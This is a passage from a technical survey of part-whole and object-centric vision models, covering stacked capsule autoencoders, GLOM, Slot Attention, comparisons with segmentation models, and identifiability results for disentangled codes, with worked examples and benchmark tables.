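Their network has a part stage and an object stage. In the part stage, a convolutional encoder gives each part capsule m six pose numbers x<sub>m</sub>, a probability d<sub>m</sub> that the part is present, and some extra features, which can set the part's colour. Each part capsule also has a template, a small picture that stays fixed after training. To rebuild the image, the decoder shifts, rotates, scales and shears each template according to its pose and pastes it into the image. The MNIST network has 24 templates of 11×11 pixels, which look like pen strokes after training.

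In the object stage, a Set Transformer (an attention network that ignores the order of its inputs) receives all the parts and outputs a set of object capsules. Object capsule k has a probability a<sub>k</sub> of being present and a matrix OV<sub>k</sub> for the object's pose relative to the viewer. A small network then computes OP<sub>k,m</sub>, the place of part m within object k. The predicted pose of the part is

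$$V_{k,m} = OV_k \, OP_{k,m}$$

For a face, this multiplies the pose of the face by the place of the nose in the face to get the pose of the nose. Training maximises the probability of the poses that the part stage found:

$$p(\text{poses}) = \prod_m \Big(\sum_k \pi_{k,m}\; \mathcal{N}(x_m \mid V_{k,m}, \lambda_{k,m})\Big)^{d_m}$$

The weight π<sub>k,m</sub> is how likely object k is to account for part m before the network compares any poses. It equals a<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k,m</sub> divided by the sum of these products over all objects and parts, where a<sub>k,m</sub> is the probability that object k, if present, includes part m. The symbol 𝒩 is a normal density centered on the predicted pose with spread λ<sub>k,m</sub>. The exponent is 0 for an absent part, so that part's term becomes 1 and has no effect.

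Suppose a stroke is at position 5, and two equally probable objects predict it at 5.5 and at 8, each with a spread of 1. The densities have the ratio e<sup>−0.125</sup> to e<sup>−4.5</sup>, or 0.882 to 0.011, so the nearer object accounts for about 99% of the stroke. This share acts as a coupling coefficient, but the network computes it without a routing loop. The model also assumes that each part comes from exactly one object, so its links form a tree when one object has nearly all of the share for each part.

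Hinton and colleagues had admitted that in EM routing, the votes can agree even though the whole doesn't fit its parts. The reversal removes this weakness because the stacked network's loss compares predicted and observed part poses directly.

Kosiorek and colleagues found that with the architecture alone, the network used either all its capsules for every image or the same few each time. They therefore added a penalty that, for K object capsules and C classes, favours activating K/C capsules per image (24/10 = 2.4 on MNIST) and each capsule in 1/C of images. The network never receives an image's label, but the penalty requires the number of classes and assumes that they are equally common. Removing the penalty lowered average accuracy on MNIST from 95.3% to 72.4%.

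The clearest evidence that the geometry helps comes from a toy task with no images. The input was a set of up to 11 points from two squares and a triangle, each randomly shifted, rotated and scaled, and the network had to determine which points belonged together. The best version of the object stage had an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 26% for a baseline that used the same encoder but whose decoder predicted the points directly instead of through matrices. Part of this advantage again came from a sparsity penalty. Without it, the error rate was around 10%.

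For images, Kosiorek and colleagues sorted the object capsules' presence probabilities into ten clusters and used labels only to match clusters to classes. They tested the network on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). IIC, in the table below, is a competing method that learns to put altered copies of the same image into the same cluster.

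| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 53.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 81.2% | – | 31.4% |
| IIC | 98.4% | – | 57.6% |
| Stacked capsules, clusters | 98.7% | 55.3% | 25.0% |
| Stacked capsules, linear classifier trained on labels | 99.0% | 67.3% | 33.5% |

The MNIST result varies considerably between runs. In a separate set of ten runs, the full model averaged 95.3% on ordinary MNIST, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points, and reached 98.7% only on a version with the digits shifted around a larger canvas. A network trained on the shifted digits scored 92.2% on AffNIST, which suggests that it handles rotations and shears absent from its training data fairly well.

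On CIFAR-10, the clusters were worse than those of an ordinary autoencoder. Kosiorek and colleagues suggest that this is because the network cannot model backgrounds and because a fixed template cannot represent a part whose appearance varies as much as a dog's head does. *DPR-CAE* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addressed the second problem by letting each part capsule mix its own template for every image from a shared bank. On randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the reconstruction error from 34.25 to 24.13. Dropping one of the sparsity penalties reduced it further, to 18.52, but left many part capsules unused, so a lower reconstruction error is weak evidence of better parts.

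The templates are probably the network's best feature for someone interpreting it, because they show directly what each part capsule detects. They help less if they change with every image.

### GLOM: a parse tree made of equal vectors

Two years later, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) conceded that capsule models "have not scaled well to larger datasets". He blamed the decision to give each type of part its own capsule. For example, a headlight and an eye look alike and occupy similar places in the front of a car and in a face. If they share a capsule, it can't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't reuse what they have in common.

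Hinton proposed a different design called GLOM, and said it was not a working system. GLOM divides the image into a grid of locations and gives each location a column of about five vectors, one per level of the part-whole hierarchy. For a location on a nostril, the column might contain vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All columns use the same weights. GLOM doesn't reserve any vector for noses or faces, so it doesn't need a list of possible parts.

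A node of the parse tree is an island, a group of locations with nearly the same vector at one level. In this example with six locations, each word stands for a vector:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | garden | garden | garden | garden | garden | garden |
| Object | face | face | face | face | plant | plant |
| Part | eye | eye | mouth | mouth | leaf | leaf |

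Locations 1 to 4 share an object vector, so they form one object. The two islands they form at the part level are that object's parts. A different image would produce different islands in the same network.

The islands are meant to form gradually. At each time step, the vector e at location x and level L becomes a weighted average of four vectors:

$$e_x^{L} \leftarrow \alpha_1\, \text{up}(e_x^{L-1}) + \alpha_2\, \text{down}(e_x^{L+1}, x) + \alpha_3\, e_x^{L} + \alpha_4 \sum_y w_{xy}\, e_y^{L}$$

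The function "up" is a network that predicts the whole from the part at the same location, and "down" is one that predicts the part from the whole. The second network also needs the location, because it has to turn the same face vector into an eye in one place and a mouth in another. The third term is the old vector. The fourth is an average over nearby locations at the same level, with weights

$$w_{xy} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, e_x \cdot e_y)}{\sum_z \exp(\beta\, e_x \cdot e_z)}$$

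With β = 5, a neighbour whose scalar product with e<sub>x</sub> is 0.9 gets about 55 (e<sup>4</sup>) times the weight of one whose scalar product is 0.1. Similar vectors therefore pull each other closer while dissimilar ones have little effect, so islands grow.

In EM routing, the coupling coefficients change from pass to pass, but the votes do not. Hinton illustrates the problem with a circle that might be an eye. The circle has no orientation and could be either eye, so its vote for the pose of the face is bound to be vague. In GLOM, context can sharpen this prediction over time.

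Hinton suggested training GLOM to fill in missing regions of images, with extra loss terms that reward agreement between the predictions and the resulting vectors. He warned that such terms can make a network collapse, so that all its vectors become nearly identical and the islands become meaningless. One remedy is contrastive learning, which also rewards differences between the vectors for different things.

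Hinton expected that GLOM, if it worked, would make transformer-like networks much easier to interpret. Even then, the islands would show only how the network had grouped parts of the image. A single vector would hold an object's identity, pose and colour, and nothing in the update gives them separate coordinates.

### Agglomerator and later attempts

*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) introduces Agglomerator, a version of GLOM. For a 32×32 image, a small convolutional network feeds an 8×8 grid of columns whose vectors have 128 numbers. Agglomerator is trained with class labels but no labels for parts. The first training stage pulls together the representations of images in the same class, and the second is ordinary classification.

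To show the islands, Garau and colleagues reduced each vector to two numbers and drew it as an arrow. On CIFAR-10 images, neighbouring arrows showed little agreement at the lowest of the five levels. At the middle levels, arrows on the same part of an aeroplane pointed the same way, and at the top level the arrows formed two islands, one for the object and one for the background. These two islands were close to each other, which Garau and colleagues attribute to training for classification, since every location then contributes to the same answer. The arrows for MNIST digits changed less from level to level.

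The error rates below come from their comparison, where they mark the CIFAR results of the last two networks as relying on pre-training with ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | smallNORB | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 capsule network | 2.70% | 0.25% | 10.6% | 82.0% | 6.8 |
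| 2018 matrix capsules | 1.40% | 0.44% | 11.9% | – | 0.3 |
| Agglomerator | 0.01% | 0.30% | 11.15% | 40.97% | 72 |
| ResNet-110 (convolutional) | – | 2.10% | 6.41% | 27.76% | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | – | – | 0.85% | 6.75% | 632 |

Agglomerator classifies CIFAR-100 images far more accurately than the 2017 capsules, but it still misclassifies two in five. Garau and colleagues think it needs pre-training on a large data set, but they lacked the computing power to do this.

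The ablation tests, in which Garau and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, are more worrying for interpretation. After 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the error was 12.8% for the full network and 12.7% without attention between columns, the mechanism that is supposed to form the islands. Replacing the networks inside the columns with linear layers raised the error only to 13.5%. Garau and colleagues say that the islands need attention to appear, but if accuracy is about the same without it, the classification may not depend on the islands. The evidence that the islands match real parts is also thin, consisting of a few example images.

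In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) still call an implementation of GLOM elusive. When they trained their earlier attempt, the Asynchronous Perception Machine, to classify images, it collapsed much as Hinton had feared, and it failed completely at assigning pixels to objects. Extra loss terms to prevent collapse made training too slow. Training the network to copy the outputs of DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision network, was faster but made it depend on a teacher that someone else had to train at scale. They had also assumed that a transformer's layers would form a part-whole hierarchy without special encouragement, and report that this was wrong.

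Modi and Rawat's new proposal represents the relation between a part and its whole by a fixed angle between two vectors. They say the network can segment images, but leave the measurements to a later paper.

### Slot Attention

Another way to avoid the headlight problem is to give the network a few interchangeable vectors that can each represent any object. Hinton calls these universal capsules. He recalls that Adam Kosiorek suggested them to him in 2019, but that he was put off by the question of which identical capsule should represent which object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) solved this by starting each vector, or slot, from a different random value.

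The input is a set of N feature vectors x<sub>i</sub>, usually one for each location in the output of a convolutional network. The K slots s<sub>j</sub> start as random draws from a single normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. Three learned matrices, k, q and v, project features and slots into a common space with D dimensions. Each pass begins by computing how much of input i goes to slot j:

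$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j) / \sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(k(x_i) \cdot q(s_l) / \sqrt{D}\right)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of one input add up to 1. If one slot takes more of an input, the others get less of it. Higher capsules compete for lower ones in the same way. Without this competition, all the slots could attend to the same object.

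Each slot then takes the weighted mean of its inputs and uses it to update itself:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}, \qquad s_j \leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small trained network that combines the old value with the new information. An optional second network refines the result. The module usually makes three passes.

Suppose two image patches come from a square, both with features (2, 0), and one comes from a circle, with features (0, 2). Slot A starts at (1, 0.5) and slot B at (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, we let k, q and v leave vectors unchanged, drop the factor √D, and replace each slot with the weighted mean of the patches. In the first pass, a square patch has a scalar product of 2 with A and 1 with B, so A's share of the patch is e²/(e² + e) = 0.73.

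| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each square patch going to A | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Share of the circle patch going to B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Slot A afterwards | (1.69, 0.31) | (1.83, 0.17) | (1.93, 0.07) |
| Slot B afterwards | (0.85, 1.15) | (0.54, 1.46) | (0.26, 1.74) |

A small initial difference between the two slots grows until each slot represents one object. If both had started at the same point, each would have received half of every patch in every pass, and they would have stayed identical.

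Slot Attention is similar to the dynamic routing of Sabour and colleagues, but it differs in nearly every step:

| Step | Dynamic routing (2017) | Slot Attention (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Equal coefficients for every link | Random slots |
| What input i sends to unit j | W<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>i</sub>, with a separate matrix for each pair | v(x<sub>i</sub>), the same for every slot |
| Measure of agreement | Scalar product of vote and output, added to a running total | Scalar product of projected input and slot, computed afresh |
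| Softmax | Over the higher capsules | Over the slots |
| Combination | Weighted sum | Weighted mean |
| Update | Squashing function, with no trained weights | GRU with trained weights |
| Meaning of a unit | Fixed, such as the digit 7 | Any object, different from run to run |

Routing can start with equal coefficients because the separate matrices already make the capsules different. Slots share all their weights, so only their starting values distinguish them. Locatello and colleagues prove that swapping two slots at the start only swaps them at the end. The network can therefore use more slots after training than during it. Slots can also represent two copies of the same object in one image, whereas a capsule can represent only one. However, a slot's number has no meaning, so an interpreter has to look at its contents each time.

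Locatello and colleagues trained the module without labels by placing it in an autoencoder. The decoder turns each slot separately into an image and a mask, then combines the images according to the masks. The only loss is the reconstruction error. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how well the masks match the true objects, ignoring background pixels. ARI compares two groupings of the pixels and is 0% for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one.

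| Encoder | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8% | 91.3% | 99.5% |
| IODINE | 98.8% | 76.7% | 99.2% |
| MONet | 96.2% | 90.4% | – |
| Ordinary network that outputs slots | 60.4% | 60.3% | 25.1% |

CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, and the other two sets contain flat shapes. IODINE and MONet are older object-centric methods. IODINE took about seven days to train, while Slot Attention took one day on the same hardware. The model in the last row produces the same number of slots without an attention step, so its result is good evidence that the architecture matters, not just the reconstruction loss. The Tetrominoes figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network cut the images into stripes. Colour probably helps too. The score on Multi-dSprites was 69.4% with white shapes on black, though a greyscale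 CLEVR6 still gave 98.5%.

Slot Attention separates objects from one another, but it does not separate the factors of each object, such as colour and size. Neither the update nor the reconstruction loss encourages the model to put these factors in separate coordinates, because the decoder can learn to undo any mixture of them. Locatello and colleagues used labels to train another network to predict each object's position, shape, material, colour and size from its slot. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* describes the final slots as "disentangled", but this is true only of the objects, not their factors. Some theorists have proved when an object-wise decoder must recover the true objects, but these proofs also concern the separation between slots rather than within them.

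Plotting the shares a<sub>ij</sub> as a map shows which pixels each slot used. Locatello and colleagues recommend using these maps to check whether a slot has specialised in something unwanted, but say more work is needed to establish how well the shares explain a network's predictions.

### Slots on realistic images

Locatello and colleagues expected their autoencoder to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. A network trained to reproduce every pixel may use its slots for patches of colour that aren't objects. The main remedy has been to change what the network reconstructs. According to *QASA* (2026), a method called DINOSAUR made slots work better on real images by reconstructing pre-trained features instead of pixels. The features come from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Other successors, such as SlotDiffusion, keep the slots but use a more powerful decoder,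 like those in image generators.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes video methods that use motion and depth to keep an object in the same slot across frames. A more recent method, Slot Contrast, trains the slots of successive frames to match.

Tian, Yang and colleagues report in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) that slots still depend too much on low-level features such as colour and too little on what an object is. They also note that most methods have to freeze the encoder, because the slots need a stable target to reconstruct. Researchers usually have to choose the number of slots in advance, a restriction that *MetaSlot* (2025) and QASA both try to remove. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) addresses a problem in video, where models split one object across several slots.

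### Slots or segmentation models?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that much of this effort is unnecessary because segmentation models, which outline every object in a picture, can separate objects before any encoding. They compared three slot methods with two such models, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), on artificial scenes built from about 1,000 scanned objects. MOVi-C scenes contain 3 to 10 objects, and MOVi-E scenes contain 11 to 23. The overlap score is the average overlap between each true object and its best-fitting mask.

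| Method | MOVi-C, ARI | MOVi-C, overlap | MOVi-E, ARI | MOVi-E, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| DINOSAUR, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models, SAM and HQES, perform better on every measure, with the largest gap in the overlap score on crowded scenes. Neither was trained on these scenes. SAM was trained on 11 million images but HQES on only 151,000, so more data doesn't fully explain the result.

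Rubinstein and colleagues then tested whether separating objects helps image classifiers, which often rely on the background, for example by recognising a waterbird from the water. Their method, OCCAM, cuts out each object, places it on grey and passes it to CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder. It picks one cut-out as the main object and classifies it. This choice matters a great deal, so they tried two ways of making it. One picks the cut-out that five classifiers label with the most confidence. The other uses the true label to find the best cut-out, which is impossible in practice but shows how well the method could work with an ideal choice.

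| Masks | Choice of cut-out | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Slots (fine-tuned DINOSAUR) | Certainty | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES | Certainty | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Slots (fine-tuned DINOSAUR) | True label | 92.1% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES | True label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

All three data sets have misleading backgrounds, and the Waterbirds figure is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. HQES masks beat slot masks in each comparison. But with the realistic choice of cut-out, both kinds of mask gave worse ImageNet-9 results than no masks. The near-perfect scores that the paper emphasises depend on using the correct answer to choose the cut-out.

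The same method can also help explain a result. CLIP is 15.0 points less accurate on photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on dirt, than on photographs of the same species in usual ones. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the background with grey, a gap of 8.5 points remained, and choosing the cut-out by certainty left a similar gap of 8.8. They conclude that the unusual photographs are probably harder for other reasons besides the background. This kind of test requires separate objects but not separate factors, and CLIP's vector for a cut-out is no more disentangled than a slot.

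Rubinstein and colleagues themselves defend the usual benchmarks for slots, with an argument they think slot researchers may not have stated clearly. In artificial scenes, researchers know the position and colour of every object and can check directly whether the code stores each object separately. In photographs they don't have this information, so they decode each slot to see whether it contains just one object. The masks are therefore a way of testing the code, not the goal. A segmentation model with better masks has not necessarily solved the same problem, because its masks show where the objects are but not whether another network represents them separately.

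HQES and SAM were trained on images with object masks, while slot methods are meant to discover objects without them. This difference matters to anyone who studies how infants come to see objects, or who works with images for which no good segmentation model exists. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that infants also use motion and depth, not just still images, and that researchers should use whatever data they have. This reply seems right for interpreting an image classifier, because the user wants to know which object the classifier relied on, and how the masks were learned makes little difference.

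This disagreement has moved researchers towards other tests. Rubinstein and colleagues found little evidence for the common claims that object-centric codes need less data or reveal causes, and called for benchmarks that measure these benefits. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) addresses what to measure besides masks. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) studies the representation of an object that forms inside a segmentation model while it computes the mask, whereas OCCAM cuts out the object and encodes it again.

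## What theory says architecture can fix

Capsules and slots both divide a code into vectors, but this doesn't determine what each number within a vector means. Theorists study this as a question of identifiability. A code is identifiable if the images and the method's built-in assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the coordinates.

### Why images alone are not enough

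*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves the main negative result. For any two or more independent factors z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>d</sub> with densities p(z<sub>i</sub>), infinitely many one-to-one functions f mix the factors completely, so that every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor, while f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z. A method that receives only images therefore cannot determine whether z or f(z) produced them.

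The simplest case needs only a rotation. Let p be the horizontal position of a square and s its size, on scales that give each of them a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1, independently of the other. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

$$a = \frac{p - s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{p + s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The joint density of p and s is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{p^2 + s^2}{2}\right)$$

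which depends only on p² + s². Multiplying out the squares shows that a² + b² = p² + s², and a rotation does not stretch areas, so a and b have the same joint density. They too are independent, with mean 0 and spread 1.

Now let g be the process that draws an image from p and s, and define a second process that starts from a and b:

$$\hat{g}(a, b) = g\left(\frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{b - a}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

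For example, p = 1 and s = 0 correspond to a = b = 0.71, and ĝ(0.71, 0.71) is the same image as g(1, 0). Drawing a and b at random and applying ĝ therefore produces the same images, equally often, as drawing p and s and applying g. The factors that vary independently are position and size under g, but under ĝ they are a, which moves the square right while shrinking it, and b, which moves it right while enlarging it. A method that learns from the images alone gets the same input in both cases, so it produces the same code. If the code's coordinates match p and s, they mix a and b, so the code is entangled under at least one of the two descriptions.

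Nothing in the distribution of images supports treating position and size as the real factors, though most people would say they are. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

The rotation works because it leaves the joint distribution of independent standard normal factors unchanged. Two uniform factors fill a square, and rotating the square changes their distribution in a way a method could detect. The general proof therefore converts each factor to a normal distribution, rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, and converts each coordinate back. For example, two uniform factors with values 0.84 and 0.50 become 1 and 0 as normal values. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76. The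 new coordinates are again uniformly distributed on the square, but each depends on both original factors.

The theorem requires independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also requires a density, so it does not cover discrete factors such as the three shapes in dSprites. It does not apply to methods that receive labels, video or known shifts. It also does not imply that a method must fail on any particular data set, because Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for. In their 2019 paper, they also trained more than 12,000 models to test how often actual methods succeed.

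*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan et al., 2023) describes two general ways around the problem. One is to assume more about the factors, such as how they change over time. The other, which is the architectural option, is to restrict the decoder so that the method can represent g but not ĝ.

### Rotating a capsule

The 2017 capsule network has no restriction that would exclude a rotated code. One can rotate a digit capsule's vector without changing the loss. Sabour and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but their equations are enough to check it.

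For a digit class j and a 16×16 rotation matrix Q, the rotated network replaces each vote matrix W<sub>ij</sub> with QW<sub>ij</sub>. It also replaces A, the decoder weights applied to the class's capsule, with AQ<sup>T</sup>, where Q<sup>T</sup> is the reverse rotation. The table shows what both networks compute for one image.

| Step | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | û = Wu | QWu = Qû |
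| Weighted sum, first pass | s = Σ cû | Σ cQû = Qs |
| Output after squashing | v | Qv, since Qs is as long as s |
| Agreement | û · v | Qû · Qv = û · v |
| Coefficients, next pass | c | c, since the agreements are equal |
| Length in the margin loss | ‖v‖ | ‖Qv‖ = ‖v‖ |
| First decoder layer | Av | AQ<sup>T</sup>Qv = Av |

The first pass starts from the same coefficients in both networks, and each pass produces the same coefficients for the next, so the argument holds for any number of passes. It also holds when a capsule is set to zero for the class-conditional reconstruction, because a rotation leaves the zero vector unchanged. The two networks therefore give the same classification, reconstruction and loss for every image, so the architecture does not fix what a single coordinate means.

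In the earlier example with two parts, a vote of (2, 0) and an output of (0.8, 0) had an agreement of 1.6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives a vote of (1.41, 1.41) and an output of (0.57, 0.57), and the agreement is still 1.6. Suppose the first coordinate originally represented width and the second slant. In a perturbation test on the rotated network, adding 0.25 to the first coordinate is the same as adding 0.18 to the original width coordinate and subtracting 0.18 from the slant coordinate, so the redrawn digit changes in both width and slant.

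This freedom is large, since a rotation in sixteen dimensions has 120 independent angles and each of the ten classes can have its own rotation. The primary capsules have it too. Their eight numbers come from a convolution followed by squashing, so one can rotate the filters of each capsule type and undo the rotation in the vote matrices. The freedom does not include stretching, because changing the length of a class vector changes the margin loss. The architecture therefore fixes that length as a measure of whether the digit is present.

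Sabour and colleagues nevertheless found that one of the sixteen coordinates almost always represents the width of the digit, while some others represent combinations of properties. The loss cannot explain this, but the training process might. With plain gradient descent and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, every rotation of a trained network would be equally likely, so a property would align with a single coordinate only by coincidence. Sabour and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Adam therefore treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, which could produce some alignment.

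Chance also explains part of what a viewer sees. If the direction for width were random in sixteen dimensions, its cosine with the closest coordinate axis would typically be about 0.5. Someone who looks through sixteen rows of redrawn digits will therefore usually find one in which width changes noticeably, even if the code has been randomly rotated.

### Does EM routing remove the freedom?

The matrix capsules of 2018 have less freedom. A vote is the product V = MW of two 4×4 matrices, so multiplying W on the right by a rotation S gives VS, which the next layer can undo. S mixes numbers only within each row of the pose and has 6 free angles, compared with 120 for a general rotation of all 16 numbers. A rotation can also mix the rows, but the whole network has to share it because every W multiplies from the right.

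Most of the remaining rotations change the cost in EM routing, because the cost sums ln σ over the entries of the pose. Suppose the votes in two entries of a row vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Their logarithms sum to −2.30. Rotating these entries by 45 degrees gives both a standard deviation of 0.71, which raises the sum to −0.68. The capsule's cost rises by 1.62 for each part assigned to it, which changes its activation. By Hadamard's inequality, the sum is lowest when the votes' deviations in different entries are uncorrelated.

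The per-entry spreads therefore generally remove the symmetry, but if two entries in a row have equal and uncorrelated spreads, rotating them does not change the cost. It is also unclear whether training moves towards the lowest-cost orientation, because the weights learn from the spread loss, which decreases when the correct class has a low cost and also when the wrong classes have high costs.

In the last layer, the network adds row and column numbers to two entries of each vote. These numbers do more to fix what those entries mean, because they do not rotate with the pose. Votes from different places can agree in the two entries only if they compensate for the added numbers, and Hinton and colleagues expect this to make the entries represent the object's fine position. This is probably the clearest case in either design of an architecture giving a specific coordinate a meaning, and it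 depends on the designer supplying a known quantity.

### Why β-VAE codes often line up with the factors

A β-VAE faces the same problem because its prior is rotationally symmetric, like the distribution in the proof above. Yet its coordinates often match the factors. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced this to the encoder's separate noise level for each coordinate, which Burgess and colleagues had suspected was the cause. If the encoder could also correlate the noise between coordinates, rotating the code would leave the loss unchanged. Leaving out these correlations, which researchers probably did for convenience, breaks that symmetry.

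Their example is a decoder that turns two coordinates, x and y, into three pixels with the values 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise with spreads σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub> causes an expected squared error of

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2$$

The KL term in the loss limits the total precision, which amounts to fixing the product σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub>. If this product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5, with much less noise on x than on y. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the error becomes 30.5σ<sub>x</sub>² + 22.5σ<sub>y</sub>², and its minimum is 52.4. Both codes reconstruct the image equally well without noise, but noise causes more than twice as much error in the rotated one, because both of its coordinates affect the image too much for either to take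 most of the noise.

The value is lowest, at 23.2, when the code is rotated about five degrees from the original. At that rotation, changes in x and y alter the pixels in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues proved more generally, again with Hadamard's inequality, that small changes in different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions at every minimum. Their proof assumes that each coordinate is either precise or pure noise that the decoder ignores, and it covers only the part of the reconstruction error caused by noise. Principal component analysis (PCA) also uses perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most.

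They tested the explanation by letting the encoder output correlated noise. On dSprites, a score similar to MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The penalty was still there, so it cannot produce the alignment by itself. The result also suggests that adding separate, adjustable noise to each coordinate of a class capsule, with a limit on total precision, might bias capsule networks toward a similar alignment.

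Principal directions match the factors only if the data happen to be arranged that way. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much disentanglement depends on this arrangement. They trained several β-VAEs, picked the one with the lowest MIG, and trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that made this model's entangled code more efficient. The pattern depended on the image's factors but didn't change their values. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum strength. The table gives the average MIG over ten runs.

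| Method | Shapes3D, original | Altered | Random noise | dSprites, original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

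SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both learn from sequences in which the factors change over time, but only SlowVAE is a variational autoencoder. Adding the designed pattern lowered the score of every variational method but left PCL's about the same, so the factors were still recoverable. The Shapes3D results are more convincing than those on dSprites, where random noise alone lowered several scores and lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that noise can hide factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

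SlowVAE's result is surprising because its assumption about time should, in theory, be enough to identify the factors. Yet SlowVAE still seems to depend on the same feature of the images as the other models. The patterns were designed to cause failure, so the experiment does not show that photographs would cause it too. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the helpful structure.

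### Decoders that separate objects

The positive results come from restricting the decoder more severely. Lachapelle and colleagues studied additive decoders, which divide the code into blocks, decode each block into an image of its own and add up the images:

$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

Here z<sub>B</sub> is the part of the code in block B, which might hold the position of one ball. To see why this helps, return to the rotated factors a and b, but let the original pair p and s now be the heights of two balls, each in its own block. Suppose that one pixel has the brightness p². In terms of the rotated factors, this is

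$$p^2 = \left(\frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2}{2} + ab$$

The term ab cannot be written as a function of a plus a function of b, so an additive decoder with a and b in separate blocks cannot produce this pixel, and the architecture rules out the rotated code. If the brightness were p, the rotated version would be (a + b)/√2, which is additive, and the pixel would not rule out the rotated code. The result therefore requires images that depend on the factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way.

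Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a method that reconstructs every training image perfectly recovers the true blocks, possibly in a different order and with the contents of each block transformed. In plain words, their assumptions are:

- The images really are sums of one image per block, and the learned decoder has blocks of the right number and sizes.
- Images change smoothly with the factors, and different factor values always give different images. The same holds for the image of each block alone.
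- The blocks affect the pixels in enough different nonlinear ways. For two balls with two coordinates each, this takes at least ten pixel values, and a 64×64 colour image has 12,288.
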